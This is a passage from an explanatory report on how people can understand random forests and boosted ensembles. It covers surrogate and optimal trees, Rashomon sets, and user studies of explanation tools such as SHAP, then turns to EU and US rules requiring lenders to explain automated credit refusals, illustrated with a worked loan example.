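This measure ignores the predictions. If someone swapped "approve" and "refuse" in every leaf of the loan tree, the distance between the two versions would be zero. The measure also ignores the thresholds, so a tree that tests for an income of £20,000 can count as identical to one that tests for £60,000. This helps explain why the most representative tree can use the same variables as the forest and still predict quite differently.

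An artificial representative tree is a new tree that an algorithm builds one test at a time, rather than one taken from the forest. The algorithm chooses from the forest's splits those that bring the new tree closest to the forest as a whole. The tree can leave out variables that seem to be noise. In the comparison it usually had no more than five tests, but it wasn't generally among the most accurate methods.

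A single tree may leave out patterns that only some of the forest's trees contain. In *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026) therefore sorted 500 trees into one to ten groups of similar trees. They chose or built one tree to represent each group and averaged the predictions of these trees. With more representative trees, the averaged predictions were generally closer to the forest's, more accurate and less variable between training samples.

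On most of the 19 real datasets, trees taken from the forest matched its predictions better than artificial ones but had more leaves. Much of the improvement seems to come from averaging. When Kronziel and colleagues picked trees at random, the larger random sets did nearly as well as the sets they had chosen by grouping.

Averaging also brings back the original difficulty on a smaller scale. Three trees with ten leaves each have 30 rules but can produce up to 1,000 combinations of rules, and no single rule determines the prediction. Kronziel and colleagues warn that large sets become harder to understand, and say that user studies are still needed to test whether their sets improve understanding.

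### Training a small model from the start

A lender can also skip the forest and train a readable model directly. The explanation then has perfect fidelity, because the lender uses the same model to decide and to explain. The readable model may be less accurate than a forest, and how much less depends partly on the training algorithm.

Ordinary tree algorithms choose one test at a time, so they can miss a good small tree. In the earlier example of the square, two diagonally opposite quarters had a value of 1 and the other two had 0. Wherever the algorithm makes its first cut, both sides still contain an even mix, so no cut seems to help. A tree with three tests separates the quarters perfectly, and an algorithm that evaluates whole trees can find it.

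Such algorithms put a price on size. The method in *Literati* minimises

number of mistakes + Σ (λ + α × number of thresholds in the test)

where the sum runs over all the tests in the tree. If an ordinary test with one threshold costs 5, the tree includes it only if it prevents at least five mistakes. The price also speeds up the search. When a group of borrowers contains five or fewer mistakes, no further test can lower the total, and the computer can leave that group alone.

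Finding the best tree is still NP-complete, so these methods work for shallow trees and moderate amounts of data. To save time, *Literati* considers only thresholds that an ordinary tree algorithm suggests, so it guarantees the best tree only among those that use these thresholds. Across 24 real datasets, its trees were more accurate than those of other leading tree methods, both on the training data and on new cases, but this doesn't show how close they come to a forest's accuracy.

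An additive model is another readable choice. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(debt share) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(income)

A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A reader can study one curve at a time, because the effect of missed payments is the same whatever the applicant earns.

For the same reason, a purely additive model can't represent the pattern in the square. If the left and right halves contribute L and R, and the top and bottom halves contribute T and B, then the values in each pair of diagonally opposite quarters add up to L + T + R + B. But in the data, one pair adds up to 2 and the other to 0. An analyst could add a term for the combination of the two features, but the reader would then have to study a surface instead of two separate curves.

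Additive models do better than a small tree when many features each have a small effect. In one simulation by Mairhöfer and colleagues, 50 independent yes-or-no variables each changed the outcome by 0.2, and a linear model predicted it best. A tree with nine tests can use at most nine of those variables. If all 50 vary equally, nine account for only 18% of the variation that a model could explain. No algorithm can find a nine-test tree that does better, because an accurate model has to use most of the variables.

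### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin's claim that many models, including some simple ones, usually predict about equally well depends on noise in the data. Two borrowers with identical applications may behave differently because one later falls ill. No model can predict the illness from the application, so even the best model makes many mistakes, and very different models can come close to its accuracy.

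Researchers call the models that are nearly as good as the best one a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For small decision trees, a computer can list the whole set. McTavish and colleagues scored trees by their error rate plus a penalty for each leaf. They then counted the trees with a depth of at most 3 that scored within 0.01 of the best:

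| Dataset | Trees in the set | Trees that differ in their decisions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 641 |
| FICO | 8,086 | 752 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 436 |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | 24,052 | 4,267 |

Most of the trees are rearranged duplicates of others. For example, a tree that tests income and then debt share can make the same decisions as one that tests debt share first. But even without the duplicates, hundreds of small trees predict about equally well.

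The best score in these counts comes from another small tree, so the counts don't show that small trees match a forest. Vidal and colleagues provide more direct evidence. On COMPAS, the forest and the pruned tree with 31 leaves had the same accuracy, 66.0%. On FICO, the forest and a tree with 16 leaves both reached 69.7%. Those forests had only ten shallow trees, but larger ensembles may add little on such data. When Emine and colleagues increased AdaBoost from 50 trees to 1,000, its accuracy on FICO rose only from 71.4% to 71.6%.

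On other problems, larger models are more accurate. In Breiman's tests on recognising letters, a forest made less than a third as many mistakes as a single tree. People can nearly always tell which letter they are looking at, so the data contain little noise. That makes a simple model much less likely to come close to the best one.

The hospital data don't fully support either side. Lengths of stay are noisy, and even 1,000 trees explained only 32% of the variation. An ordinary tree explained 21%, and ten rules explained 31%. The ten rules were a simple and accurate model, as Rudin would expect, but they formed a scorecard rather than a tree, and Liu and colleagues found them by first training a large ensemble. In their wider tests, rules extracted from ensembles were also more accurate than small models of the same size built by three other methods. Those methods didn't include the newest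 algorithms for finding optimal trees, which might narrow the gap.

Having many good models also complicates the explanation. Two trees from the same Rashomon set may be equally accurate overall but give different results for a particular applicant. One might lead to a refusal because of missed payments, and the other to an approval. Even an applicant who fully understands the first tree could reasonably ask why the lender chose it.

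The four-rule loan tree approves some people only if they have more debt, a fault that its accuracy on past borrowers wouldn't reveal. Given a list of several hundred trees that predict about as well, a loan officer could look for one in which more debt never helps an applicant.

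## Do explanations help people understand a forest's decisions?

Explanations help people answer some questions about a forest, such as which features most affect its predictions. They help less with how the features combine or why the model makes mistakes, and people often misread the explanations without realising it. Most of the evidence comes from small experiments with professionals and students. The best-known result seems to show that a forest is no harder to understand than a single tree.

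### A forest, a tree and a formula

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property for *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). The school workers judged models that predict which students will fail their final year, so that a school can offer them tutoring. The property workers judged models that predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors can choose which ones to inspect.

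Each participant saw two models in random order. One was a random forest, with or without a SHAP chart of how each feature contributed to the prediction. The other was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear model, shown as a formula. For each model, participants anticipated its prediction for one student or house and named the feature most important to the model overall. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

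The table compares the forest with the two readable models taken together. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were the same. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | School workers | Property workers |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating the prediction | no significant difference (p = 0.30) | no significant difference (p = 0.30) |
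| Naming the most important feature | no significant difference (p = 0.09) | no significant difference (p = 0.11) |
| Feeling of understanding | no significant difference (p = 0.09) | higher for the forest (p = 0.01) |
| Confusion | lower for the forest (p = 0.004) | lower for the forest (p < 0.001) |

Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes may be as explainable as readable models. They say in their discussion that none of the four measures differed between the two, but their statistics show that people found the readable models more confusing.

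The comparison also hides differences between the two versions of the forest. School workers anticipated its predictions best without the SHAP chart, while property workers did best with it. Property workers who saw the forest without the chart did significantly worse than those who saw the tree.

Bell and colleagues suspect that extra information overloads people. Among school workers, 20% found the forest without SHAP confusing, compared with 27% for the tree, 38% for the forest with SHAP and 53% for the linear formula. Confused workers were also worse at anticipating predictions, except when they saw the forest without SHAP. Overload also fits the apartment-price experiment, where seeing all eight weights made people worse at guessing the model's predictions.

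The tree did worst when people had to name the most important feature. These are the property workers' answers:

| Feature chosen | Tree | Linear model | Forest without SHAP | Forest with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living area | 30 | 5 | 12 | 9 |
| Area above ground | 24 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| House grade | 20 | 71 | 45 | 75 |
| View | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Living area of nearby houses | 0 | 2 | 10 | 1 |

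With the tree, only 30 of 76 people chose the most popular answer, so at most 39% were right. Bell and colleagues report that many chose either the feature at the root (the mistake described earlier) or one at the end of a branch, even though they had already seen which features were most important.

### What those questions could measure

Everyone in the experiment saw a ranking of the features by their importance to the model as a whole, so even the forest "without SHAP" came with an explanation. Because nobody saw a forest without the ranking, the experiment can't show how much the ranking helped.

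The ranking also made one question very easy. For the forest without SHAP, the page showed each student's details in rows, shaded darker for more important features, so people only had to find the darkest row to name the most important feature. Some still answered wrongly because the question came with the details of one student or house, and they named the feature that mattered most in that case. Bell and colleagues think this made the scores too low.

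People may also have been able to anticipate predictions without learning much about the model. One feature was the student's first-year grade, and a teacher would expect a student with poor first-year grades to struggle later. If the forest had learned the same pattern, the teacher's guess would often match its prediction. Each person also anticipated only one prediction per model, with two possible answers, so a random guess would be right about half the time.

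Bell and colleagues accept that their questions concern what a model does, not how it works. They compare this to using a television without knowing how it produces a picture. But people can predict a model's decisions correctly without having even a rough idea of what they are based on. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people used explanations to predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial data. Some predicted its decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

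Bell and colleagues also suggest that a black box can be both the most accurate model and the easiest to understand. In the property data, the best black box was correct for 85% of the houses it would have sent assessors to inspect, compared with 78% for the best readable model. But no participant saw that black box, which was a boosted ensemble. The random forest in the experiment scored 78%, the same as the tree.

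The experiment shows that a diagram or formula is not necessarily easier to use than a ranking of features. But participants didn't have to say how two features interact or what change would reverse a prediction, neither of which can be read from a ranking, so the results don't establish that they understood the forest.

### Data scientists and SHAP

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people who build models get more from a SHAP chart. The researchers planted errors in census data on income. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made models trained on the data predict unusually high incomes at that age. They then watched 11 data scientists examine a model. Five used SHAP charts of a boosted ensemble, and six used the curves of an additive model.

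On average, the data scientists noticed only 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four questioned the jump at age 38. Another saw it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some trusted SHAP because it was popular, even though they didn't fully understand its values.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real charts, but they found the explanations just as reasonable and were no less willing to deploy the model.

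Across the two tools, only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score in explanations of single predictions, and 55% didn't understand it at all. Many thought it was the model's prediction or the person's actual income group. Participants with more experience of machine learning read the tools' charts more accurately and were more reluctant to put the model into use.

In this survey, people who used the additive model answered more questions about their charts correctly and reported less mental effort than people who used SHAP, although the additive model and the ensemble were almost equally accurate. This may be because the additive model consists of the curves that readers see, while SHAP values summarise an ensemble that they never see. But the two tools also draw their charts differently, which may explain some of the gap.

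### Reading a tree in place of the forest

A surrogate tree gives the reader rules instead of a list of contributions. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, built one for a random forest that predicts the risk of diabetes. Their algorithm generates artificial patients who resemble those in the data and runs the forest on each. It uses the forest's predictions to choose the tree's first test, then generates more patients for each branch, so it has plenty of cases even deep in the tree, where few real patients remain.

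They tested the result on 46 graduate students who knew machine learning. Each student answered five questions about a surrogate tree with 31 nodes and five about a shorter list of rules that also imitated the forest. One question was which patients a hospital should help to stop smoking to reduce their risk of diabetes.

The students did significantly better with the tree, even though it was much larger. On one question, 91% answered correctly using the tree and 65% using the list. To answer it from the list, they had to notice that only the first three lines applied to patients taking arthritis medication.

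These scores measure how well the students understood the surrogate. To see whether the surrogate's answers were also true of the forest, Bastani and colleagues checked four of the five questions against it. The tree's answers matched the forest on all four, and the list's answers matched on three. Four questions about groups of patients are too few to show that the tree explains individual predictions reliably. When the researchers repeated the extraction using 2,000 invented patients at each step, two trees had only about half their nodes in common. Another run might therefore have given the students a different set of rules.

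The tree also revealed a problem that a ranking of features would not have shown. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it assigned a low risk to those with any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician said that these conditions have no known connection with diabetes, but suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had recently seen a doctor, who might also have helped them lower their risk. The data supported this explanation, since similar patients who hadn't seen a doctor had a higher risk than those who had made one visit.

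As with asthma in the pneumonia model, a hospital that relied on the forest might withdraw care from the patients it was helping. None of the diagnoses in this part of the tree was among the forest's 40 most important features. The tree showed the pattern, but a physician had to suggest the reason for it.

### The fraud team's dashboards

The Dutch insurer Achmea used a far larger model to look for fraud in sick-leave insurance. It combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each, with about 1.3 million tests in total. Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018), in *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, built two dashboards to explain its predictions. They used three techniques:

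- **Contributions** track how the estimated risk changes along a case's path through each tree. In the earlier example of 100 borrowers, 50 defaulted, but only 15 of the 60 on one side of the first test did. For a borrower on that side, the test lowers the risk from 50% to 25%, so its feature receives −25 percentage points. The method adds up these changes along the path and averages the totals over all the trees.
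- **Curves** show how the prediction for one case would change as a single feature varied.
- **Local rules** come from the paths that the case follows. The software shortens these rules and keeps the ones that best match the forest's predictions for similar invented cases.

Five fraud experts tried the dashboards and were very positive about them. They preferred the rules because they found them clear and concise. But the three techniques gave conflicting results about which features were important. The experts didn't question this, even when the researchers prompted them to, and neither did the company's data science teams.

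The disagreement doesn't mean any of the techniques was wrong. Most of the curves were almost flat because no single feature changed the prediction much on its own, but a feature can still contribute in combination with others. Someone who understood the techniques could have learned from the disagreement that the model relied on combinations of features.

The experts also took the explanations as evidence of what causes fraud, although the model had learned only which facts tend to occur together. Collaris and colleagues suggest that the experts had an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do.

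### Exploring a forest on screen

Some visual tools let people explore the forest themselves. *VisRuler* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2022) draws each rule in a set of random forests and AdaBoost ensembles as a point, with similar rules close together. The user can select a group of points and compare the conditions of those rules.

Twelve researchers who worked with machine learning tested the tool on data about happiness in different countries. After an 18-minute video and five minutes of practice, they answered five multiple-choice questions:

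| Question | Correct answers (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Which feature would you remove? | 12 |
| Which models perform well on every measure? | 9 |
| How many cases need a human decision because the models and rules conflict? | 9 |
| Which features matter most for one of the happiness levels? | 12 |
| Which low value counts against placing one country in that level? | 11 |

These scores are much better than guessing, which would average three correct answers per question. The three people who missed the question about models all chose the same alternative, which led to a different number of conflicts in the next question. Their choice may have been reasonable, since Chatzimparmpas and colleagues took the correct answers from their own analysis. Nobody answered the questions without the tool, so the test doesn't show how much it helped.

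*Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues, 2025) presents software that groups similar trees. It shows which features each group uses and at what level, and users can open individual trees. Two experts tested it on a forest that identifies types of glass from their chemical composition. Both could find the most important features, judge the forest's accuracy and say which type it got wrong most often.

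They had more trouble explaining the mistakes. Both found several possible causes but weren't sure they had enough information, because no single feature accounted for the errors. The less experienced participant also couldn't judge how well the groups represented the whole forest. Both relied heavily on the drawings of single trees, the most familiar part of the display. With only two participants, the test can't show how common these difficulties are.

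Experience with machine learning doesn't remove this kind of difficulty. In a test of *FINCH* (2025), a tool that shows how features combine in a black box's predictions, all the participants were highly experienced. They quickly understood the display for one feature but found interactions between features hardest.

### Testing explanations on the job

A person who can answer questions about a forest may still not make better decisions with it. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that testing whether an explanation is useful requires the real task, real data, the people who normally do the job, and a design that separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

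The researchers worked with an online retailer that uses a random forest to score purchases for fraud. Three professional analysts reviewed past purchases and could approve them, decline them or pass them to a senior colleague. The researchers measured the revenue lost through mistakes as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. In their calculation, approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, because it can attract more fraud and lead to penalties. Declining a genuine $100 purchase costs $80, partly because the customer might not come back.

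The analysts reviewed 500 purchases under each condition:

| Information shown | Revenue lost | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Details and the forest's score | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| Score and randomly chosen features | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
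| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME each listed the six features it rated most influential. None changed the losses significantly compared with the score alone, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The analysts still felt more confident when they had these explanations.

Random and irrelevant features in an explanation, such as the last digits of an internet address, didn't increase the analysts' confidence. Unlike many people in the survey by Kaur and colleagues, they apparently noticed when an explanation made little sense. They knew the subject well, and the last digits of an address are an obviously bad reason to suspect fraud.

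In an earlier experiment with the same three analysts, Jesus and colleagues found that explanations made decisions more accurate. Half the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the later one. Jesus and colleagues also counted every mistake equally and didn't let analysts refer a case to a colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues think these simplifications made the explanations look more useful than they were.

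The later experiment also has weaknesses. It included only three analysts, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order. They used TreeSHAP before the random and irrelevant features, so by the end they may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations, which would have made them faster.

Amarasinghe and colleagues list Bell and colleagues among researchers who used "proxy users", people without experience of the job. This is only partly fair, since Bell and colleagues' participants did work in schools and property. But they weren't responsible for a real student or tax inspection, and they typically spent less than ten minutes on the questions. Online experiments may also screen out the people who struggle most. *CoAX* (2026), which tested how people predict an AI's decisions, included 335 participants but excluded another 165 who failed a simple comprehension check.

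Tests on the job have the opposite limitation, because they measure whether an explanation is useful, not whether anyone understands it. An analyst might understand why the forest gave a purchase a high score but learn nothing new, because the explanation cites the delivery address and the card's history, which are already on the screen. To measure understanding separately from usefulness, an experiment could record the analysts' decisions and also ask them what would have lowered the score.

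### Liking an explanation and understanding it

Many studies still measure neither. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) compares TreeSHAP explanations that use different sets of features, some selected partly because people can understand them. Participants rated the explanations and chose the ones they preferred. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, healthcare professionals who treat heart disease liked SHAP best of three types of explanation, but none met all their needs. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* uses SHAP to explain boosted ensembles for intensive care, but its researchers acknowledge that they didn't test how clinicians understand the results.

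The studies that tested understanding suggest that people do best when the answer is visible in the explanation. School and property workers could usually pick out a forest's most important feature, and graduate students could follow a surrogate tree. People had more difficulty working out what a chart leaves out or how several features combine. Training in machine learning helped people read the charts, but recognising a suspicious pattern often took knowledge of the subject, as with the physician and the nail infections.

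Hardly any of these participants were studying decisions about themselves. The nurses in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* were an exception, because the system planned their shifts. After an hour of training, 82 of the 156 nurses regularly looked at its SHAP explanations, and those who looked more often tended to be more satisfied. The researchers didn't check whether the nurses understood the explanations.

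## What must a person refused credit be able to understand?

When a lender refuses an application automatically, EU law requires that the applicant be able to understand the decision well enough to contest it. US lenders must state their main reasons for a refusal. Neither rule requires the applicant to understand the whole model. Both specify who has to understand and for what purpose, which definitions of interpretability often leave open.

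### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case began when an Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK. The credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

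An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the firm gave her nothing more. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, a court in Vienna asked an expert what she should receive. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, and the value it assigned to each fact about her. To let her check the formula, the firm would also have to provide scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers.

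In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that people can't effectively use their GDPR rights to express their view of an automated decision and contest it unless they understand the reasons for it. The firm must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets this standard, so a lender could not comply just by sending an applicant all 500 trees of its boosted ensemble. The lender also could not refuse to explain on the ground that the ensemble is too complicated, since the Court held that complexity does not remove the duty.

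The Court suggested that the firm might satisfy the duty by telling CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, but it left that decision to the court in Vienna. It also required the explanation to match what had really happened, so Dun & Bradstreet had to account for the gap between the good score it sent CK and the bad score that led to the refusal. If a firm believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of them, if any, the person may see.

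The judgment concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The same Court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). The revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026, covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. Applicants can ask for a clear explanation, put their case to a human and request a review.

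### Stating reasons in the US

In the US, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to send a written notice that either gives the reasons or tells the applicant of the right to request them within 60 days, as the trade association America's Credit Unions explains in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* The lender must give the specific, principal reasons and can't just write that the applicant's score was too low.

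The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of reasons that a lender must give for refusing credit, but advises in its official commentary that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Under the stricter European standard, the applicant should learn how the lender used the data.

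In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when their algorithm is too opaque for them to identify those reasons easily. It withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. Under another circular, which the CFPB (2024) first released in September 2023, lenders may not tick a reason from the checklist on its sample forms if that reason does not accurately describe why they refused. This circular appears to remain in force.

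Withdrawing guidance did not change the regulation. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) confirms that lenders using machine learning must still explain their principal reasons specifically and accurately. But the CFPB has removed or narrowed three other fair-lending protections in Regulation B. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued over those changes in October.

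Some states go further. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to design it so that the organisations using it, which the Act calls deployers, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known limits and, where applicable, include information that helps to explain its output. A bank that builds its own ensemble is both provider and deployer, so its developers must give this information to their own colleagues.

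Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), entitles an applicant to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right also covers refusals in which a loan officer makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 13 for credit systems to 2 December 2027. But the postponement doesn't cover the chapter containing Article 86, so that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, as the amended text in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows.

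Refused applicants may not be able to use Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit models as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The AI Act also exempts systems already in use by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, that exemption applies to Article 86 too, so a bank could keep an old ensemble for years without having to give anyone an explanation under the Act. The bank would still have duties under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

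### One refusal and four readers

Suppose a bank's boosted ensemble has 500 trees that happen to add up to a simple formula (the numbers are invented). Every applicant starts with a score of 1.1. The score falls by 1.0 if debt repayments take more than 40% of the applicant's income, the applicant has missed two or more payments, or both. It also falls by 0.3 if the applicant has been in their job for less than two years. The bank approves applicants who score above 0. Its staff have the trees but don't know the formula.

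One applicant has all three problems and scores 1.1 − 1.0 − 0.3 = −0.2. The bank uses Shapley values to find its reasons. Assume that one in five applicants has each problem, independently of the others:

| Fact about the applicant | Contribution to the score | Decision if only this fact were different |
|---|---|---|
| Debt share above 40% | −0.32 | refuse |
| Two or more missed payments | −0.32 | refuse |
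| Less than two years in the job | −0.24 | approve |

The chance that an applicant has neither a high debt share nor missed payments is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the calculation reveals the debt share before the missed payments, the expected score falls by 0.64. If it reveals the missed payments first, the debt share makes no difference. The debt share's contribution is the average of 0.64 and 0, which is 0.32. Time in the job contributes less, but it is the only one of the three facts that would have reversed the decision if it alone had been different.

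The applicant needs to know which facts the bank used, whether they are correct and what would have changed the result. A notice that gives only the two largest contributions, debt and missed payments, can leave out a fact the applicant needs to check, even if it looks specific and accurate. Suppose the bank has recorded the wrong starting date for the applicant's job, and correcting it would have secured the loan. The notice doesn't mention the job, so the applicant has no reason to check that record. Listing all three reasons would solve the problem here, but a real ensemble may use dozens of features, and a notice would have to leave some out.

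The main reason for a refusal also depends on the comparison group. For credit scores, the CFPB commentary allows comparison with either all applicants or those who only just passed. The table uses all applicants. Those who only just passed scored 0.1. All of them had a high debt share, missed payments or both, and all had been in their jobs for at least two years. Compared with them, this applicant's debt and missed payments contribute nothing, and time in the job accounts for the whole difference of −0.3. Time in the job therefore becomes the main reason, and it is a more useful one than the table gives.

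An explanation of the kind the Court of Justice suggested could be just as short. The bank could write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had been in the job for two years. It could add that lower debt and fewer missed payments would have been enough together, but that neither would have been enough alone. Staff can check each statement by changing the application and running it through the ensemble again.

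The loan officer has to answer the applicant's questions and, if the applicant requests a review, decide whether the refusal was reasonable. The officer might know that the applicant is a nurse who recently moved between hospitals, so the new job is weak evidence that they could lose work. An officer who saw only the two largest contributions wouldn't realise this was relevant. A list of reasons helps, but the officer also needs to be able to try out changes to the application, know which kinds of applicant the model is unreliable for, and have the authority to overrule it.

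The bank's model validator, who checks models independently of the people who built them, has to judge how the ensemble treats applicants in general, and one applicant's reasons are almost no help with that. The validator needs the trees, the training data and the code that selects the reasons. FinRegLab describes checking whether an explanation technique is reliable in the setting where the lender uses it. For instance, the validator could take 1,000 refused applicants, change each one's data to fix the first problem listed on the notice, and count how many the ensemble would then approve. A low count would show that applicants can't treat the reasons as advice, though it wouldn't prove the reasons false.

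US banks have some freedom in how they do this work because the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) contains no enforceable standards. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the guidance jointly in April, replacing guidance from 2011. It covers models such as boosted ensembles but not generative AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

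The supervisor needs evidence about the bank's decisions as a whole. The supervisor could learn from thousands of notices that the bank sends nearly everyone the same vague reason, but would need the outcomes for each group to check whether it refuses more women than men with similar finances. The supervisor also needs the validator's results and enough access to repeat the tests.

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a framework for assessing AI. The framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is named after the administration's term for the technology. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework, which creates no new requirements for banks. According to the framework, AI leaves a bank's legal obligations unchanged but may make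 an outcome harder to explain because it is opaque. The campaign group Better Markets objects that the framework ignores the risk to fair lending when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, as reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

### Can a true reason mislead?

Short reasons can mislead when a model's features interact, even if every reason is true. The applicant in the example might spend a year paying off debt because it came first on the notice, apply again after changing jobs, and be refused again. Xuan and colleagues' interviews about credit card charts showed that readers easily make this mistake. SmarterArticles reports that a legal scholar in Poland calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". It also describes work by three researchers in Germany showing that people can't use the most popular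 explanation methods to find out whether the decision about them was wrong.

Defenders of short explanations can reply that the law aims to let people contest or correct a decision, which requires much less than understanding the model. To get the record corrected, an applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payments only has to learn that the bank used those payments, not how they interact with debt in 500 trees.

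This reply is convincing for mistakes in the facts the bank discloses, but it doesn't justify a notice that omits the decisive fact. An applicant who doesn't know that a new job mattered can't contest the weight the bank gave it. The legal aim therefore supports a short explanation only if it would lead the applicant to an error or objection that could change the result. In the example, the explanation based on changes passes this test, while the notice with two reasons fails it.

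Explanations based on changes are also limited because the bank chooses which changes to mention. In an ensemble with dozens of features, many changes might reverse a refusal, and the bank could leave out one that would draw attention to an embarrassing rule, such as a test on postcode. The applicant cannot notice the omission, but a validator or supervisor with access to the ensemble could search for the missing changes.

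The explanation also describes only the decision the bank has already made. If the bank retrains its ensemble before the applicant reaches two years in the job, the new model may still reject them.
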